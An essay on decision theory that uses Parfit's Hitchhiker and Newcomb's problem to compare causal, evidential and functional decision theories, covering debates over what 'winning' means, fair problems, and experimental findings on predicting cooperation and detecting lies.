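An expectation always depends on what someone knows. A comment on *Rationality is Systematized Winning* gives an example. Someone rolls two dice and offers you a bet. You win $100 if the dice total less than 5 and lose $10 if they total more than 5. If you haven't seen the dice, you should expect to gain about $9.44. But someone who has peeked and seen a six knows you will lose $10. So the claim that followers of FDT get more utility in expectation is incomplete until we know whose expectation is meant, and at what time.

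MacAskill thinks that by winning, Yudkowsky and Soares most often mean utility over a lifetime. This measure is clearer, but it makes the best theory depend on which problems a person will face, and success in one kind of problem may not carry over to others. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues for this reason that the money EDT's followers win in Newcomb's problem doesn't vindicate their theory. Yudkowsky and Soares agree about EDT, because it does badly when a gene causes both smoking and cancer. They think FDT does well in both cases. But they accept that no theory can do best in every setting, since someone could always punish people for following it, so they restrict their claim to fair problems, which they define only informally.

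MacAskill also says that claiming FDT does better in the standard cases begs the question. A follower of CDT who takes both boxes believes that this choice has the higher expected utility. The theories disagree about what expected utility is, so each does best by its own definition.

### Expected utility by the prior

In comments on MacAskill's essay, the researcher Abram Demski defines the relevant measure more precisely, as expected utility according to the prior for the decision problem. UDT wins in the sense that its policy has the highest expected utility according to its own prior. He thinks this measure is well defined for problems with a single agent, though it doesn't yet deal with several agents or with uncertainty about logic. He says Yudkowsky and Soares didn't use it because they concentrated on difficult cases where uncertainty about logic makes it unclear.

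MacAskill finds the measure unconvincing. He gives the example of someone whose prior was that they would prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus sandwich, but who has since tried both and found that they prefer hummus. He says that avocado has the higher expected utility by the prior, but that they should obviously have the hummus.

Demski replies that we should use the prior to evaluate policies, and a policy can respond to what the person learns. "Take whichever one I turn out to like" is better by the prior than "take avocado no matter what". Suppose the prior gives a 60% chance that the person prefers avocado, and the preferred sandwich is worth 10 and the other 4. Always taking avocado has an expected utility of 7.6, always taking hummus has 6.4, and taking whichever one they prefer has 10. So even by the prior, someone who has learned that they prefer hummus should take it.

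This answers the objection and shows why the hitchhiker case is different. A person's policy about sandwiches doesn't affect which one they like, so they can find the best policy by choosing the best act for each observation separately, which is also what they would do if they updated on it. But the traveller can't find the best policy by considering the town separately, because what he would do there changes how likely he is to get there.

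Demski's measure gives the ordinary answer in ordinary cases and recommends paying in Parfit's Hitchhiker. But a causal decision theorist can offer an equally precise measure, expected utility calculated with the agent's current probabilities. This measure also recommends hummus, but it recommends keeping the $1,000.

Demski does have a reason to prefer the prior. He says a decision problem should come with a way of reliably putting agents into it, which he calls a construction, and we should judge agents by how well they deal with the construction as a whole. To put someone in the traveller's position, we would have to leave them in the desert and have a driver predict what they would do. If we do this to 2,000 people, most of the refusers will die, and we can't ignore them just because we described the problem from the point of view of someone in town.

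This seems right as a rule for running an experiment, but it is less clear that it determines what a participant should do once they know how their part turned out. Demski acknowledges that when MacAskill describes a problem from the point of view of someone who already has the evidence, UDT in a sense "changes the problem" by going back to the prior. He thinks this is legitimate when the description implies that things could have gone differently. But this leaves open how far back to go. We could start when the driver stops, when the traveller decides to drive through a desert, or before he knows whether he will ever own a car. Meacham's theory raised the same difficulty about which probabilities count as initial.

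### Can we define winning without choosing a theory?

Clifton and DiGiovanni, two AI safety researchers, argue in *Winning isn't enough* (2024) that appeals to winning give us very little guidance. They had often heard people say that we can choose between decision theories by seeing which one gets the most utility. They consider four things this claim might mean and find all of them inadequate.

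The most precise account of winning is that we should avoid dominated strategies, those certain to be worse than some alternative. Clifton and DiGiovanni accept this, but point out that it rules out very little. It doesn't rule out refusing to pay a driver whose predictions are right 99% of the time, because a refuser has a small chance of a free ride, which is better than anything a payer can get. If the driver were never wrong, refusers would always die and payers would always lose only $1,000. Even then, refusing would be dominated only if we compared whole plans from the desert, since in town paying is certainly worse.

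Winning could also mean doing well in the long run. Some learning methods guarantee that if you try different strategies and keep using the ones that work, your results will eventually approach the best possible. But these guarantees assume that you can always try again after a mistake, and a traveller who experiments with refusing to pay probably can't.

Perhaps the traveller could look at what has worked for other people. If he knows that payers usually got a ride, he has some reason to be a payer. But Clifton and DiGiovanni point out that past success is a guide only if whatever caused it is still present. The traveller has to judge whether this driver resembles the earlier ones, and he can't base that judgement only on how well his judgements have worked before, since he would then have to ask whether that past success is still a guide.

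The last possibility is that a theory wins if it recommends what already seems right to us. Many people feel sure that the traveller should pay, but this intuition about what to do doesn't measure how well anyone does, so it can't provide the objective test that winning seemed to offer.

Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that we also need principles we accept for other reasons, such as Occam's razor, which gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. With enough of these principles, we can say what it means to achieve our goals. One combination they describe leads to maximising expected utility using a prior that favours simple hypotheses, updated on all one's evidence. A traveller in town who used this standard would keep his money, because his evidence includes that he is in town. If he judged whole policies by the prior without updating, he would pay.

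Some readers wondered who Clifton and DiGiovanni were arguing against in their essay. One didn't know anybody who thought that avoiding dominated strategies was enough to tell us what to do, and asked for quotations. Clifton and DiGiovanni answered that they had often been in discussions where people appealed to whatever "performs the best" without noticing the problem. Another reader thought that winning was a loose enough idea to include fitting one's beliefs to the evidence, so separate principles were unnecessary. Clifton and DiGiovanni replied that this looseness was their complaint.

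A more substantial reply defended winning as a good way to see what is wrong with taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. On this view, an agent's choice can affect whether they ever face that choice, so it matters which possibilities are real. Someone who compares payoffs in a fixed table overlooks this. The reply explains well why a traveller who would refuse to pay shouldn't expect to reach town. But a traveller who is already there knows which possibility is real, and an opponent will say that this is why he should keep the money.

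Another reader defended the essay on the grounds that any precise definition of winning already contains a decision theory. This idea comes from Caspar Oesterheld, whom Clifton and DiGiovanni cite. Oesterheld suspects that agreeing on a measure is about as hard as agreeing on a decision theory, because it is fairly easy to get from one to the other. It is certainly easy in the hitchhiker case. Measuring success by the results of everyone in the desert gives a theory on which the traveller should pay, while measuring it by the results of people in town gives one on which he should refuse.

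I think this is right about measures that are supposed to show which act is rational. But we can calculate the averages in the table without a decision theory, and they are useful for other purposes. A rescue service that wanted to know which travellers were most at risk would count everyone in the desert, whatever its view of rationality. The blog post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* compares arguments about decision theories to arguments about the best programming language, and denies that there is a fact about which is better until we say what "better" means. But once we have a purpose, there may well be a fact about which theory serves it best.

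### What if a government could choose everyone's decision theory?

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists often say one theory gets a case right and another gets it wrong without explaining how they measure performance. He proposes imagining a policy-maker who can influence which theory people follow, perhaps through education, and who wants to maximise people's average utility. He then measures a theory *d* by E(U(d)), the average utility people would have if the policy-maker made everyone follow *d*.

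This is different from comparing people who already follow different theories, because those people may differ in other ways too. Sjölander proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT by this measure if people have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory uses, and if the theory they follow affects their utility only through what they do. The second condition holds, for example, when a gene causes both smoking and cancer and people's decision theories have no effect on who has the gene.

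In Newcomb's problem, it may fail. The predictor might be able to tell which theory someone follows from their eye movements, body language or brain activity, and so the theory can affect what is in the box before the person does anything. Let x be the small prize and z the large one. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to expect two-boxing if everyone follows CDT than if everyone follows EDT. Assuming that the predictor is accurate enough for followers of EDT to take one box, followers of CDT gain x by taking both but lose z with an additional probability of Δ. So CDT does better when

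Δ < x/z.

With the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, x/z is 0.001. CDT therefore does worse if adopting it raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

The result depends on how the prediction responds to a change of theory, which is different from how accurate it is. A predictor who relied only on people's age, sex and education might be very accurate. But if the policy-maker persuaded everyone to follow EDT, those traits would stay the same, and so would the predictions. Δ would be zero, and CDT would do better.

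Sjölander doesn't discuss the hitchhiker or FDT, but we can measure paying and refusing in the same way. Suppose the driver ignores the travellers' faces and asks only where they grew up. Of the 2,000 people in the desert, half come from a town where 99% of people would pay, and half from a town where only 1% would. She takes everyone from the first town and nobody from the second. As before, she rescues 990 of the 1,000 payers and 10 of the 1,000 refusers, so payers do far better on average.

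Now the government teaches everyone to pay, or teaches everyone to refuse. The average losses are:

| | Driver asks about hometowns | Driver reads faces |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone would pay | $500,500 | $10,990 |
| Everyone would refuse | $500,000 | $990,000 |

If the driver goes by hometown, she takes the same 1,000 people either way, so teaching them to pay only costs them the fee. If she reads faces with 99% accuracy, teaching them to pay saves most of their lives. We can't tell these two drivers apart from the original count of payers and refusers, even though it included everyone in the desert. To conclude from such a count that it is better to be a payer, we need to know that payers do better because they would pay. FDT makes the same distinction, which is why its followers wouldn't pay a driver who took everyone wearing a wedding ring.

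Sjölander's measure is precise and applies to every theory in the same way, but it isn't neutral between them. It measures the effects of an intervention, so it evaluates the policy-maker's choice as a causal decision theorist would. Sjölander says that the right measure depends on whose perspective we take. If drivers read faces, a causal decision theorist in government should have schools teach children to pay. She can still think that a traveller who learned this lesson and is now safely in town would be better off ignoring it.

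## Does the driver's test reward irrationality?

Among everyone stranded in the desert, those who would pay the driver do far better than those who would refuse. Philosophers who defend refusing accept this but deny that it makes paying rational. In their view, the driver favours people who will later act irrationally.

They are answering an argument that goes by the name "Why ain'cha rich?", after the taunt that two-boxers hear from one-boxers. Applied to the hitchhiker, it runs:

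1. Travellers who would pay do better on average than travellers who would refuse.
2. The best explanation is that paying is rational and refusing is irrational.
3. So paying is rational.

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells prefers this version to one that assumes that rational people maximise expected return, because one-boxers calculate that return as EDT does.

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the standard answer, which Lewis quotes. If someone is very good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will be rich. Lewis changes "rewarded" to "pre-rewarded", because the irrational choice comes after the reward and doesn't cause it. James Joyce gave a similar defence in 1999. As Yudkowsky and Soares summarise it, we shouldn't think less of someone for being in a situation that punishes rational dispositions.

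### Can a predictor embarrass every theory?

Lewis hoped that everyone could accept this answer, whatever their theory, but found that they couldn't. He imagines a predictor who changes sides and fills the opaque box only if she expects the agent to make whichever choice EDT calls irrational. That choice would then be strong evidence of a million dollars, so EDT would call it rational. The story contradicts itself in this way whether the choice is taking one box or both. So no predictor can reward the choice that one-boxers call irrational, the way Newcomb's predictor rewards the choice that two-boxers call irrational. Lewis regretfully called the result a standoff, because two-boxers can consistently think that the one-boxers' riches prove nothing and one-boxers can consistently disagree.

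Lewis's proof doesn't apply to the hitchhiker case, because it requires the agent to be unsure, when choosing, whether the reward has come, and the traveller in town knows he has been rescued. Paying is therefore irrational under EDT, even though the driver rescued him because she expected him to pay. Followers of EDT die in the desert as often as followers of CDT, so they need the same excuse they reject from two-boxers, that the test rewards irrationality.

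In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow presents a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe reminds Erica of an earlier game with transparent boxes. Both women found the big prize missing, while Fred saw a million dollars and left the extra thousand behind. Erica agrees that Fred chose badly, even though he ended up richer than she did. She explains that he had different evidence, so he wasn't making the same choice. If Erica applied this to the hitchhiker, she would compare a traveller who pays only with others who have reached town. Among them the refusers are richer, so her argument for taking one box gives the traveller no reason to pay.

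Followers of FDT can taunt both groups, and Lewis's reasoning protects them from a similar taunt. Suppose the driver takes only travellers who would do in town whatever is irrational by FDT's standard. If refusing to pay were irrational, refusing would get them a free lift, so FDT would recommend it after all. If paying were irrational, paying would save their lives, so FDT would recommend that instead. Seeing the town makes no difference, because a follower of FDT still considers the cases in which the driver leaves him behind.

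### The driver doesn't ask why anyone pays

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that bad theories do well in some problems. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", the rule of choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet. It usually works badly, but it works well if a predictor rewards exactly the people who follow it and punishes everyone else. That success is not a good reason to adopt the rule, and causal decision theorists can say the same about one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

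One of Yudkowsky and Soares's two replies is that "this problem rewards irrationality" can explain a theory's success only if we have other grounds for thinking the theory is bad. We have such grounds for the alphabetical rule, and they think we have them for EDT, because it tells people not to smoke when smoking is harmless. But they think FDT gives the right answer in that case. Using this explanation against FDT therefore assumes that FDT is irrational, which is the question in dispute.

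The other reply is that the alphabet-loving predictor responds to how people decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what they will do. A driver who predicts payment also responds only to what people will do. She would take a follower of CDT who had signed a contract with a large penalty for not paying, and another who would feel terrible about cheating a rescuer. Both would pay, and both would be rational by CDT's own standard. She would even take a follower of the alphabetical rule, since "pay" comes before "refuse". (If he thought of his options as "keep the money" and "pay", she would leave him behind.) So she isn't rewarding irrationality as such. But the alphabetical traveller's survival also shows that we can learn little about a rule from its success in one problem.

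Greene agrees that irrationality isn't the condition for the reward, but doubts that Gibbard, Harper and Lewis thought it was. On Greene's reading, they claim only that the predictor rewards one-boxing and that one-boxing is irrational. A causal decision theorist can likewise accept that the driver cares only about payment and still say that she rewards future payers, that a selfish traveller who pays in town acts irrationally, and that rational selfish travellers therefore do worse. Greene thinks people who hold this view should accept that conclusion without softening it by blaming the predictor.

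### What makes a problem fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. This excludes a mind reader who gives a million dollars to anyone who follows EDT, or to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They say that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT across fair problems, and that they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair one in which it loses.

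Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't make the definition of a fair game precise. Suppose Fiona follows FDT, and someone who owns a copy of her punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, but followers of other theories might win. The game seems to satisfy the definition, because the outcome depends only on what each player does, yet it is plainly unfair to Fiona. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing her result with that of Carl, who follows CDT, in a game that punishes people for acting like a copy of Carl. But they don't know how to find the matching game in general.

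Now suppose the copy goes to a driver who never makes mistakes. She takes only refusers if Fiona's copy would pay and only payers if it would refuse, so Fiona dies either way.

If the driver has a copy of Carl instead, the copy refuses to pay, so she takes only payers, as the ordinary driver does. The two drivers differ only in what they would have done if Carl's decision procedure had led him to pay. The ordinary driver would have taken him, while the driver with the copy would have left him, because the copy would have paid too. We have to rely on this counterfactual to call the ordinary driver fair to Carl. But if Carl's decision procedure settles that he refuses, the counterfactual requires the same procedure to give a different answer. Critics of FDT distrust this kind of counterpossible.

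Greene proposes a similar restriction, that the conditions for reward in a suitable test must not essentially mention the theory the agent follows. Similarly, poisoning every patient who takes a flu drug doesn't show that the drug is ineffective. The restriction rules out a driver who leaves people behind for following CDT. It rules out the driver with Fiona's copy only if mentioning a copy of Fiona counts as essentially mentioning her theory. Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every suitable test, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares hope that one theory might at least match its rivals in every fair problem.

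Even without copies, their definition takes some work to apply to a driver who reads faces. Most refusers never reach the town where they would refuse, so "behaviour" has to include what they would do there. A driver who predicts payment then passes the test, apart from her occasional mistakes. A driver who detects only insincerity seems to fail it. She usually gives a lift to a naive traveller, who promises sincerely because he doesn't foresee that he will keep the money, but not to a sophisticated one, who would also keep it and can only bluff. We could count making a sincere promise as behaviour, but then it is hard to see which states of mind wouldn't count.

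The verdict also depends on where the problem begins. If it begins in town, the payoffs don't depend on the procedure people use to decide, so it looks like a fair problem too, and followers of FDT end up $1,000 worse off than people who don't pay.

### Does the traveller control what the driver reads?

Wells thinks riches can be evidence of rationality, but only when people had equal opportunities. In a case he calls Bluecomb, an observer puts a million dollars in the opaque box for anyone with blue eyes. Blue-eyed Blue takes one box every month and grows rich, and green-eyed Green takes both and stays poor. But Blue wastes $1,000 a month, while Green does as well as anyone in his position could. Wells says the same of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor uses a brain scan, one-boxers get rich because they tend to have the brain property she rewards, not because they choose well.

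The traveller's face would look different to the driver if he became someone who would pay, whereas Blue's eyes would stay blue if he decided to take both boxes. So in the desert the traveller has some control over what she reads, provided he can change his disposition, although Parfit denied that he could do this just by deciding to pay. By the time he reaches town, she has already read his face, and he can no more change that than the colour of his eyes.

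Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish sharply between claiming that people have no say in what decision procedure they use and claiming that they have no say in what they do. But the traveller chooses whether to pay only when he can no longer affect what the driver saw. FDT treats that choice as though it settled both the payment and what the driver saw, whereas CDT treats it as settling only the payment.

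Greene compares decision theorists to researchers testing drugs, and Greene's answer depends on whether they vary people's acts or the theories people follow. Varying travellers' acts in town favours refusing to pay, while varying their theories before they meet the driver favours paying. Like Gauthier, Greene finds it odd for rationality to hold someone back, so Greene favours testing theories. Greene calls the approach of judging theories by their results in such tests "success-first" decision theory.

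The test must begin when a person can adopt a theory. If a predictor made its prediction before someone was born, no theory that person adopted could affect it, and we would be testing whatever process produces such people. The driver meets an adult who already has a way of making decisions, so the hitchhiker case qualifies, and the test favours a theory that tells the hitchhiker to pay.

Greene finds weaknesses in earlier success-first theories. McClennen's doesn't help people who hear about a prediction too late to make a resolution. Meacham's avoids this problem, but if we apply it causally, the right choice depends on the probability people assigned, before having any evidence, to the prediction not having been made yet. In Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor, this implies that someone who put that probability below one in a thousand should take both boxes. Greene doubts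 that anyone could specify such a probability.

### An argument from free will

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, uses the term "opportunity defence" for the reply that poor two-boxers never had a chance to be rich. He attacks it with an example from the free will literature. Black wants Jones to vote for Obama and has put a chip in Jones's brain. The chip detects a pattern that always appears just before Jones chooses to vote for McCain. If the pattern appears, Black will make Jones vote for Obama instead. It never appears, and Jones votes for Obama without Black intervening. Suppose we grant that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

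Now Jones has to press one of two buttons. Pressing O gets him $1,000 and pressing M gets him nothing. The chip detects a pattern that always appears just before he chooses M. If it appears, Black adds a million dollars to whatever Jones gets, whichever button he presses. This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which pressing M corresponds to taking one box. Ahmed argues as follows:

1. Jones has an opportunity to press M, because Black doesn't interfere with his choice.
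2. He has no opportunity to press M without getting the million, because Black has arranged things so that this can't happen.
3. So he has an opportunity to get the million.

If this is right, Jones can't press O and then complain that he never had the chance. The second step relies on the same idea of a lost opportunity, so a two-boxer can avoid this conclusion by saying that Jones could have voted for McCain after all.

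The argument is harder to apply to the hitchhiker. Jones has both buttons in front of him whatever the chip detects, but a traveller the driver has left in the desert can't pay her in town. A traveller who reaches town has already been rescued, so proving that he had an opportunity to be rescued gives him no reason to pay.

### Baseball bets and a coin toss

We can also test whether riches show rationality by looking for cases in which followers of CDT end up richer. Frank Arntzenius proposed one in 2008. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games, and before each game you must make one of two bets. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether you will win or lose your bet.

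EDT recommends betting on the Red Sox whether you learn that you will win your bet or lose it, because winning $2 is better than winning $1, and losing $1 is better than losing $2. So followers of EDT always bet on the Red Sox and lose 70 cents a game on average. According to Arntzenius, followers of CDT always bet on the Yankees and gain 70 cents.

Wells reports that Ahmed and Huw Price reply that this comparison mixes two points of view. Before hearing the prediction, a follower of EDT would also prefer to bet on the Yankees. After hearing it, people who bet on the Red Sox do better than others who heard the same prediction. At both points, followers of EDT can expect to do no worse by taking the bet it recommends. Schwarz objects that Ahmed measures success by the expected payoff given what the agent knows when choosing, calculated in EDT's way, so his argument for EDT assumes EDT. Schwarz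 thinks arguments from riches always beg the question in this debate, whichever theory they favour.

Like Erica's remark about Fred, Ahmed and Price's reply compares only people who have the same information. It can therefore support one-boxing when the box is opaque, but it can't support paying the driver in town.

Wells notes that in the baseball case, CDT's advice becomes unstable for someone who hears that they will lose. If they expect to bet on the Yankees, they should infer that the Yankees will lose and switch to the Red Sox, but once they expect to bet on the Red Sox, they should switch back for the same reason. Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that knowing the consequences of a choice in advance creates no new problem for CDT. The traveller avoids this instability because, once rescued, he knows what he would lose by paying, whichever act he expects to choose.

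Wells accepts that Arntzenius's example fails and offers his own. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000, which gets you nothing extra. A predictor has guessed which you will do, and she controls a light. She turns it on if the box contains the cheque and she expects you to take it for free, and off if it contains the bill and she expects you to buy. Otherwise she tosses a coin. You can look at the light before choosing or pay $2,000 not to.

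If the predictor is never wrong, the average results for people who look are:

| | Light on | Light off | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who buy the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 | −$2,000 |
| People who take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 | $1,000 |

Buyers do better than the others whether the light is on or off. They do worse overall because they see the light off three times in four, compared with one time in four for the others. After looking, a follower of EDT would buy the box whatever the light showed. He can foresee this and would rather not buy, so he pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average, whereas a follower of CDT looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000. The predictor never touches the contents of the box, so Wells concludes that both had the same opportunities and that the difference is due to EDT.

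In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed replies that Wells hasn't described a decision problem in which this is true. He identifies four decision problems the example could describe, and says followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each, though typically because they have better opportunities. The table shows how this could happen after someone has looked. When the light is on, every buyer's box contains the cheque, but only two-thirds of the free boxes do. Ahmed also offers a case in which he says followers of CDT have equal opportunities and still end up poorer.

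Wells's case doesn't count against FDT. Buying always costs $3,000 and never changes the chance of a cheque, so the best policy, which FDT follows, is to take the box for free whatever the light shows. The policy of paying the driver is different because it changes the traveller's chance of a lift.

### Receiving money and earning it

By the end of Gallow's dialogue, Chloe holds that rational people create wealth but don't necessarily end up wealthy. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, Erica averages $900,000 and Chloe $101,000. But on average Erica had $901,000 in front of her and left $1,000 behind, whereas Chloe took everything she could. Chloe compares this to judging an investor by what he did with the fortune he inherited.

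This idea applies equally when people can see the outcome. The payer in town has received a rescue worth $1,000,000 and then thrown away $1,000. If we count only the difference between what he gets by paying and what he would get by refusing, he has done badly.

However, Chloe's standard sometimes favours choices that predictably leave people poorer. Suppose envelope Y always contains $20, and envelope X contains $100 if a predictor expects you to take Y and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right 90% of the time. People who take X average $10, so they waste $10 by not taking Y. People who take Y get $20 but would have averaged $90 from X, so they waste $70. Chloe takes X because it wastes less, and on average she ends up with half as much as Erica, who takes Y.

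Erica still thinks she deserves credit for the million in Newcomb's problem, because leaving the thousand behind is evidence that the million is there. She couldn't say the same about the traveller in town, because his rescue is already certain and paying provides no further evidence of it. To credit him with his rescue, we would need FDT's claim that it depends on how he decides, even after he knows it has happened.

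### A driver who simulates the traveller

Neal, writing in August 2026, thinks that the right answer to Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor works, and that CDT always gives that answer. He argues for taking both boxes when the predictor relies on statistical patterns in people's histories and physical characteristics. Participants have plenty of time to think after such a predictor has filled the boxes, and nothing they think can change the contents.

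Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate each participant's thoughts. If the right kind of information processing is enough for consciousness, the simulated participant would also be conscious and couldn't tell that they weren't the real one. Someone deciding whether to take one box might then be the simulation, in which case taking one box would cause the predictor to fill it. CDT therefore recommends taking one box. If the simulations are somewhat unreliable and the predictor runs several, the best choice may be to decide at random.

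The same reasoning could apply to a traveller who already sees the town. If the driver decides by simulating what he would think and do there, the simulated traveller sees the town too, so seeing it no longer proves that the rescue is over. If he thinks there is more than about one chance in a thousand that he is the simulation, and he cares what happens to the real traveller, he should pay according to CDT. But this argument works only if he is unsure whether the driver has already decided. Parfit's stranger notices a blush or a tone of voice instead of running a simulation, so a traveller who has reached town with him can be sure that the stranger has already decided.

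## Do people who are disposed to pay do better in practice?

Most real drivers can't simulate a passenger's thoughts, so they have to go by a face, a voice and a short conversation. This could be enough, because by the earlier calculation paying is the better policy if the driver is right just over 50% of the time and acts on her judgement. Psychologists have measured how well people do at two similar tasks, predicting whether someone will cooperate and telling whether someone is lying.

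### Predicting cooperation after a conversation

In 1993, the economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan ran the best-known experiment on predicting cooperation. They put 99 people into groups of three strangers, who talked for 30 minutes before each played a prisoner's dilemma with each of the others. The players knew the game was coming and could promise to cooperate, but nothing enforced the promises. Two cooperators got $2 each, and two cheats got $1 each. If one player cheated and the other cooperated, the cheat got $3 and the cooperator got nothing. The players made 198 predictions about one another's choices and were right more often than chance.

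In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) combined this experiment with two replications and three similar studies of their own. One of their own studies found no sign that people could predict whether their partner would cooperate. But across all six, the odds that a player predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high when the partner cooperated as when the partner cheated (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). They describe this effect as small, and the results varied a lot between studies.

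If a driver judges payers and refusers equally well, an odds ratio of 2.19 corresponds to about 60% accuracy, and even the bottom of the confidence interval corresponds to about 54%. At 60% accuracy, with the usual fee and loss from dying, a payer's expected loss is $400,600 and a refuser's is $600,000.

People seem to guess less accurately how others will treat them when they don't know what to look for. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) had 105 students chat in threes for ten minutes and only then told them about the game. The students guessed correctly how a partner had treated them 109 times out of 206, when chance would have given about 108. In 87% of cases, they guessed that a partner had treated them the way they had just treated that partner, so they may have been judging others by themselves. The hitchhiker case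 is closer to the 1993 experiment, because the driver and the traveller both know what the traveller is promising.

The basis for the driver's judgement also matters. Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, asked people online to guess how students had played a prisoner's dilemma. Some saw a few seconds of video, some a photo, some only the player's gender and some only an identification number. People who knew only the gender guessed better than chance, and those who saw a photo or video did no better than that.

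A driver who relied on gender might therefore be right more than half the time. But as with the driver who looks for wedding rings, becoming a payer wouldn't improve anyone's chances of a lift.

### Detecting lies

People are only slightly better than chance at detecting lies. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who were right 54% of the time on average. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

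Suppose the driver is an average judge of honesty and takes everyone she believes, which means 61% of honest payers and 53% of lying refusers. A payer's expected loss is then $390,610, and a refuser's is $470,000. Paying remains the better policy until the fee reaches about 13% of the value of the traveller's life. But the outcomes differ from those Yudkowsky and Soares describe, since out of 1,000 travellers of each kind, 610 payers and 530 refusers survive.

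A driver who is an expert at detecting lies might not do much better. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a later analysis by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo of how well individuals judge whether someone is lying. The best scored about 75%, no higher than the best score that guessing would have produced, and experienced judges did no better than others.

Newer work has found similar results. A February 2026 paper, *Influence of Stimulus Layout and Social Presence on Deception-Related Eye Movements*, still puts human accuracy at detecting lies at roughly 54%. *I Told You So!*, from January 2026, found no significant difference in accuracy between people who watched recordings, people who only heard them and people who read transcripts. So it might not matter much whether the driver can see the traveller's face.

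In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), human judges were right 46% of the time, and an algorithm trained to detect lies was right 67%. If a driver were right 46% of the time about both payers and refusers, refusing would be the better policy, because she would be more likely to take a refuser than a payer. If the algorithm worked as well on travellers' promises, a driver who used it would give them a strong reason to become payers.

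People can detect lies much better when they know who has an incentive to lie. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) gave some speakers such an incentive, and judges who knew about the incentives were almost perfect at telling lies from truths. The speakers' behaviour hadn't revealed who was lying. The driver already knows that every traveller has an incentive to promise and then refuse, so she needs to know which of them care about anything besides the money.

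### When is it worth the driver's while?

These comparisons assume that the driver acts on her impression of the traveller. But if she is self-interested, she will stop only if the chance of payment times the fee exceeds the cost of the trip:

pR > c.

The chance p depends on her impression and on how common payers are. Let s be the share of payers among travellers, a the chance that a payer seems trustworthy to her, and b the chance that a refuser does. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a trustworthy-seeming traveller will pay is

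p = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b).

Suppose the trip costs her $500 in fuel and time, so that for a $1,000 fee she needs better than an even chance of payment. If her impressions are right 60% of the time, she gets these results:

| Share of payers | Chance of payment if he seems trustworthy | Chance of payment if he doesn't | Whom she takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 86% | Everyone |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | Those who seem trustworthy |
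| 20% | 27% | 14% | Nobody |

Being a payer helps only in the middle row, where the driver acts on her impressions. If 90% of travellers pay, she takes everyone and the refusers save $1,000. If only 20% pay, she leaves everyone in the desert. With 60% accuracy, she has reason to act on her impressions only when payers make up between 40% and 60% of travellers. With 99% accuracy, the range is from 1% to 99%. A driver who is barely better than chance is therefore accurate enough to make paying worthwhile if she acts on her impressions, but she will rarely have reason to act on them.

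The traveller could also offer more money. For $10,000, the driver needs only a 5% chance of payment, so she would take everyone in all three rows. The larger offer would also save travellers who would refuse to pay, unless it led so many people to refuse that the driver stopped believing anyone.

In *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, Woike and Kanngiesser (2019) tested a choice close to the one the traveller faces in town. Online workers could take $0.50, or take $2 and make an unenforced promise to pay back $1 later. Among people who understood the arrangement, 89% of those who promised paid the dollar back, compared with 11% of a group who could pay it back but hadn't promised to. With sums a tenth as large, 98% kept their promises. Most people in these studies said they had an obligation or were following a norm.

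If travellers were this reliable, the driver in the example would take everyone. But people tend to underestimate how often others keep promises. In another of Woike and Kanngiesser's studies, 95% of people in one group kept a written promise, while others guessed that only 58% would. A driver who expected 58% of travellers to pay would turn away those who seemed untrustworthy, so being disposed to pay would again help a traveller get a ride.

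The experiment involved a few dollars rather than $1,000. These workers also got the larger sum just by promising, so those who broke their promises ended up better off. The experiment therefore shows that many people would pay, but it doesn't show that they benefit from being disposed to do so.

### Payers in a simulated population

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* tests whether payers would spread if successful agents had more offspring. It simulates 3,000 agents, half following CDT and half FDT, who play Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes as a model of the hitchhiker case. The prizes are 10,000 and 1,000, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. After every 100 rounds, the program copies 1% of the agents and removes 1%, with high earners more likely to be copied and low earners more likely to be removed. It also assigns a random theory to 0.1% of the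 agents.

FDT quickly takes over, and the population looks the same after 200 generations even if everyone starts with CDT. This isn't surprising, because followers of FDT average 9,910 a round and followers of CDT average 1,100. Followers of FDT leave the smaller prize behind only when that is the better policy, which here requires a predictor that is more than 52.6% accurate. Otherwise they choose as CDT does, so their expected payoff in this game is never lower. With random prizes and accuracies, FDT quickly dominated in three of the first six runs, and the predictor was at least 68.9% accurate in all three.

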